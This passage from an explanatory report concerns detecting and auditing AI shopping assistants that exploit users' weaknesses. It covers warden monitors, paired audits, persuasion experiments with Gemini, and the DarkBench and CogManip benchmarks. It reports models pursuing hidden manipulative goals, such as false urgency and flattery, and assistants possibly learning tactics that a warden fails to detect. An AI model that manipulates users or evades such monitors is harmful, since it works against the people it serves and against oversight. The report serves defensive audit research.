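Even the weakest wardens provided most of the protection. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. The wardens' full messages reduced the adversary's success by 23 points more than a fixed warning without an explanation, which suggests the content of the advice matters. But simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these results are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect Ana. As in the human study, giving the adversary a profile of the user made no significant difference.

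The three most successful adversaries in the simulations were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published rules against manipulation by spring 2026, when the experiments took place, but their models still pursued hidden goals when a prompt told them to. The prompt described the task as a "social interaction exercise", so the models may have treated it as role play.

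None of the adversaries had trained against a warden. If a company trained its assistant to sell while a warden monitored it, the assistant might learn tactics the warden didn't detect, just as the filter failed to detect the new tactic in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Who runs the warden, and what it needs to know

If Ana's company ran the warden, it could instruct the warden to ignore the company's sales messages, or keep adjusting it until it stopped reducing sales. An independent warden would be safer, and the results for weak models suggest that a consumer group or the maker of Ana's phone could afford to run one. It would need access to the conversation, which the company might refuse. Its owner could also misuse Ana's trust. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, so an owner that sold coats could steer her towards its own by having the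 warden warn her about every other shop. A duty of loyalty would make sense for whoever runs the warden.

The warden in the study had no information about the user beyond the conversation. That can be enough to catch an adviser who pushes a fund with worse expected returns, because the conversation includes the figures. It probably isn't enough to protect Ana. The warden's instructions were to look for tactics such as false urgency and to stay silent when a request seems routine. But "Only two left" is true, and nothing in the conversation shows that Ana rushes or that she returns most of what she buys in a hurry.

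The warden would need its own model of Ana to recognise the message as exploitation. It could work with less data than the company has, perhaps just her monthly spending limit and her returns. It could also stay silent about purchases well within her limit, which might reduce false alarms. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running wardens locally to protect users' privacy. A warden on Ana's phone could read her limit and receipts without sending them to another company.

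## How to audit an assistant for exploitation

A warden on Ana's phone has access only to her conversations, so it can't detect whether the assistant treats her differently from other customers. An auditor can find out by comparing conversations. To show that the assistant exploits her haste, the auditor has to establish that its behaviour changes with its user model, that the change uses her haste, and that it works against her.

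An assistant can meet some of these conditions without exploiting anyone's profile. If it shows "only two left" to every visitor, it may be pressuring them all, but it isn't using its user model. If it looks up Ana's size and shows her coats that fit, it uses the model but not a weakness. If it notices her haste and suggests waiting a day, it uses the weakness for her benefit.

### The paired audit

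A paired audit changes one thing about the customer and keeps everything else the same.

1. The auditor writes two profiles with the same age, coat size and spending limit. Only one of them shows a habit of buying quickly when stock is low.
2. She prepares a set of requests, such as 20 questions about different clothes that are nearly sold out, and fixes the prices and stock figures.
3. She sends every request many times with each profile, in random order and always in a new conversation, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
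4. Raters who don't know which profile the assistant had mark each conversation for pressure cues, using a written definition.
5. She compares how often the cues appear with each profile.

The matched customer needs a different history, for example one in which she keeps what she buys. If the auditor only deletes the line "buys fast when stock is low", the model could still infer the habit from Ana's other records. Both profiles should be equally long and have the same instructions, since an instruction to personalise may have caused much of the sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found. If the assistant has only an implicit user model, the auditor can't edit it without special probes but can vary the earlier conversations that shape it.

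Suppose, with invented numbers, that the raters find pressure cues in 24 of 400 conversations without the haste profile and in 44 of 400 with it. The rates are 6% and 11%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 400 conversations per profile, this gives an interval of about 1.2 to 8.8 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 conversations per profile and the same rates, the interval would be about −2.7 to 12.7 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the profile had no effect.

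The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if the 400 consist of 20 requests repeated 20 times. All 20 extra cues could come from a single question about one coat. The auditor should therefore calculate the difference for each request and check that it appears in many of them. She should also decide in advance which weaknesses to test. If she tested 20 weaknesses on an assistant that ignored every profile, she would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

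### Adding a measure of benefit

A difference in pressure cues doesn't show that Ana is worse off. The assistant might have written "only two are left, but you sent back the last three things you bought in a hurry". A rater could reasonably mark that as a scarcity cue, even though it gives her a warning she needs about rushed purchases. The assistant could also exploit her without any pressure cue, by not mentioning a cheaper coat that will be in stock all winter.

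The auditor therefore needs to measure how well the user does. This is easiest when a decision has a right answer, as in the index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. The auditor could tell the assistant that one customer panics when an offer is about to end, then check whether it recommends the worse fund to that customer more often than to others. Buying a coat has no right answer, but the auditor can judge Ana's purchase against her own spending limit. The auditor could also ask volunteers a week later whether they would make the same purchase again, and refund those who wouldn't.

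| Pressure cues with the haste profile | Results for the user | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Worse | Exploitation |
| More | No worse | Warnings that mention the stock, or pressure that didn't work |
| No more | Worse | Exploitation by other means, such as leaving facts out |
| No more | Better | Help |

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation may include pressure that fails, so someone has to read the replies in the second row. The audit also needs a baseline for "worse". An assistant that gives patient customers excellent advice and hurried ones mediocre advice treats them unequally, but the hurried ones may still do better than they would alone. Adding a group that shops from a plain catalogue would show whether the assistant leaves anyone worse off than they would be without it.

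### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both the model's behaviour and its effect on people. They ran nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: Britain (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants considered a national policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

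About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The figures below show how many of the people who initially leaned the other way changed sides.

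| Subject | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards, and telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people changed sides. In health, only the version told to manipulate did better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on health, and the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually persuasive. In finance, people who had talked to either version were also more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen investment, but the differences in donations and supplement purchases were not significant.

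The researchers use *propensity* for how often a model uses manipulative techniques and *efficacy* for how well it influences people. An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version of the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. The first version manipulated more than three times as often but changed hardly any more minds. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where the model maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

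An audit that only counts pressure cues measures an assistant's propensity to manipulate, so an assistant could pass while steering people effectively with few obvious tricks. Findings from one country may also not apply in others, since results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The study can't show whether information about someone's weaknesses makes a model more manipulative, because the researchers varied the model's instructions, not the information it had about the person. They leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. Their design would suit a paired audit if auditors kept the hidden goal fixed and changed only the profile. The audit would also need an honest assistant for comparison, since the cards were one-sided too.

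### DarkBench and CogManip

Experiments with thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Benchmarks are cheaper because they use standard prompts and AI judges. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke dark patterns. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models in 1,000 scenarios about topics such as shopping, emotional support and life plans.

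| | DarkBench | CogManip |
|---|---|---|
| What the tested model receives | A single prompt | A hidden goal and a description of the user's vulnerabilities |
| Who plays the user | Nobody, since there is no conversation | GPT-4o, for four turns |
| What the score measures | Whether a dark pattern appears, in six categories | The strength of 15 manipulation strategies, from 0 to 10 each |
| Who judges | Three AI models | GPT-4o, which also reads the tested model's reasoning |

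On average, dark patterns appeared in 48% of the DarkBench conversations. The most common was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, at 79%. Sycophancy was the least common at 13%. One of the six categories, harmful generation, includes giving advice on crimes, which has little to do with manipulating the user. The prompts are also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so 48% is not an estimate of how often people encounter it in ordinary use.

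*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the benchmark to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models, and found average rates of about 28% and 29%. The drop doesn't show that models improved, because the prompts and categories changed too. One new category, "asymmetry abuse", is similar to Ana's problem. It covers replies that exploit a gap in knowledge that the user has admitted, to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. The models did this in about 18% of cases. But the user states the gap in the prompt, so the test doesn't show what a model would do with a weakness it had inferred.

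CogManip gives the model the kind of information that Ana's company has. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) had average total scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine. Consumer advice was among the highest-scoring subjects, though false urgency averaged less than 1 point out of 10. The models relied more on flattery and hiding their aims.

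Instructions strongly affected some models. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. The same change had almost no effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. An auditor who tests a model without a shop's instructions may therefore learn little about the shop's assistant. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically test the private instructions companies give their chatbots.

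CogManip always gives the assistant a description of the user's vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether that description changes the assistant's behavior. An auditor could turn it into a paired audit by running it a second time with the description removed from the assistant's instructions but kept in the simulated user's.

### Simulated users and AI judges

Simulated users can make a model look more or less manipulative than it would be with people. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with language models in place of participants. When they told the model to manipulate, the rate of replies with manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% with people to 64.5% with simulated users. When they gave it only a hidden goal, the rate rose from 8.8% to 22.3%. With no persuasive goal, the rate was 1.9%.

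The prompt for CogManip's simulated user gives it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering when the assistant targets its weaknesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often a real person would give in. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and how well the simulated user kept its independence. But the same AI judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation, and the correlation uses averages over many conversations, which hides most of the variation between them. Akbulut and colleagues found no such close relationship with real people.

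AI judges are more reliable on clear cases than on the borderline ones where auditors most need help. The DeepMind judge was right about 95% of the time on a set of clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set with many borderline replies, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, though the humans may have been wrong as often as the judge. On a small sample, experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with ordinary raters, but agreement with both was poor (0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

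The CogManip judge is instructed to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the model planned it, and not to give a zero lightly, which pushes its scores up. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for each rater's habits, the judge's scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.459. That is far better than chance, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

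A judge that makes errors at the same rates for both profiles will usually understate exploitation rather than report it falsely. In the example with 6% and 11%, suppose the judge misses 30% of the real cues and wrongly flags 5% of the clean conversations. It would report about 9% and 12%, shrinking the difference from 5 points to about 3. A judge that knows which profile the assistant had is more dangerous, because it may look harder for pressure on the customer who rushes. CogManip shows its judge the assistant's private reasoning, but an auditor should not do this if the reasoning mentions the profile.

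### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

An auditor could also look at what users do instead of what the assistant writes. *Attractor Inversion*, the 2026 proposal by George and colleagues, does this for the choice and response tasks in which Dezfouli and colleagues had steered people. It fits a neural network with only four internal units to the record of a person's choices. It then calculates the network's fixed point, which is where the person's preference would settle if she kept picking one option and never got a reward. If a user's fixed point lies outside the range found among people who haven't been steered, the auditor treats that as evidence of steering.

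In the choice task, the fixed point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds when an adversary controlled the rewards. This corresponds to choosing one of the two squares about 75% of the time instead of about 44%. The method needs no access to the system that set the rewards, so it would suit a regulator who has logs but not the company's software.

The fixed point also predicts who is easy to steer. Measured before any manipulation, it had a correlation of −0.60 with people's later susceptibility. The 36% who resisted had started with almost no preference. George and colleagues present this as a way to identify people at risk before anyone manipulates them. A company could use the same calculation to choose its targets, so the audit tool is also a model of users' weaknesses and needs the same protection as Ana's profile. Part of the correlation could also be a measurement artifact if susceptibility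 means the change from the starting value, because anyone whose starting value came out too low by chance would seem to have moved further.

Nobody appears to have tested the method on conversations or on logs from a real product. The choice task produces a hundred simple choices in a few minutes, with a known reward after each, whereas Ana buys a few items a month and sees different text every time. Researchers would need to know how often the method raises false alarms when someone's tastes change for ordinary reasons. They would also need a reference group that no company has steered, which may be hard to find among people who shop online. A drift also doesn't show whose interests it serves, since Ana's fixed point might move too if the assistant's reminders taught her to wait.

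### What auditors need access to

Outsiders can learn a good deal from the public product. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that researchers examining chatbot interfaces found a companion app, Cute AI, that asked departing users to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Outsiders can also run a paired audit by opening test accounts and giving each a different history. This works best for weaknesses that show up in a few conversations. A year of hurried purchases and returns would be slow and expensive to fake, and the company might notice and block the accounts.

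An auditor with access to the company's systems could use real profiles. She could have the assistant answer a sample of past requests again, with and without the customer's profile, and send the new replies to no one. She could also check the company's sales tests, its instructions to the assistant and the training objective. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. That reasoning also applies to Ana's assistant.

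Such an audit would expose sensitive information unless the auditor limited what left the company. She could run her code on the company's computers and take away only totals, such as "24 of 400" and "44 of 400". Even totals can reveal something about one person. If she published a count for 400 customers and then another for the same group without Ana, the difference would show how the assistant had treated Ana. Adding a small random number to each total would hide any single customer and barely affect a difference of 20. When raters have to read whole conversations, the auditor could use invented profiles or recruit volunteers who agree to share their own.

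Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators who would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

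The stated aims of these projects mostly concern other dangers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to Ana's problem, a six-week review that will look at how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted). The review could cover exploitation if Transluce checks whether those tests include users with different memories and weaknesses.

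Confidentiality could also limit what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could disclose the redactions. A company might be just as reluctant to publish which messages make its customers buy. If Ana's shop built its assistant on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, evaluators who study the model may never see the shop's customer profiles or commissions, so the shop would need its own audit.
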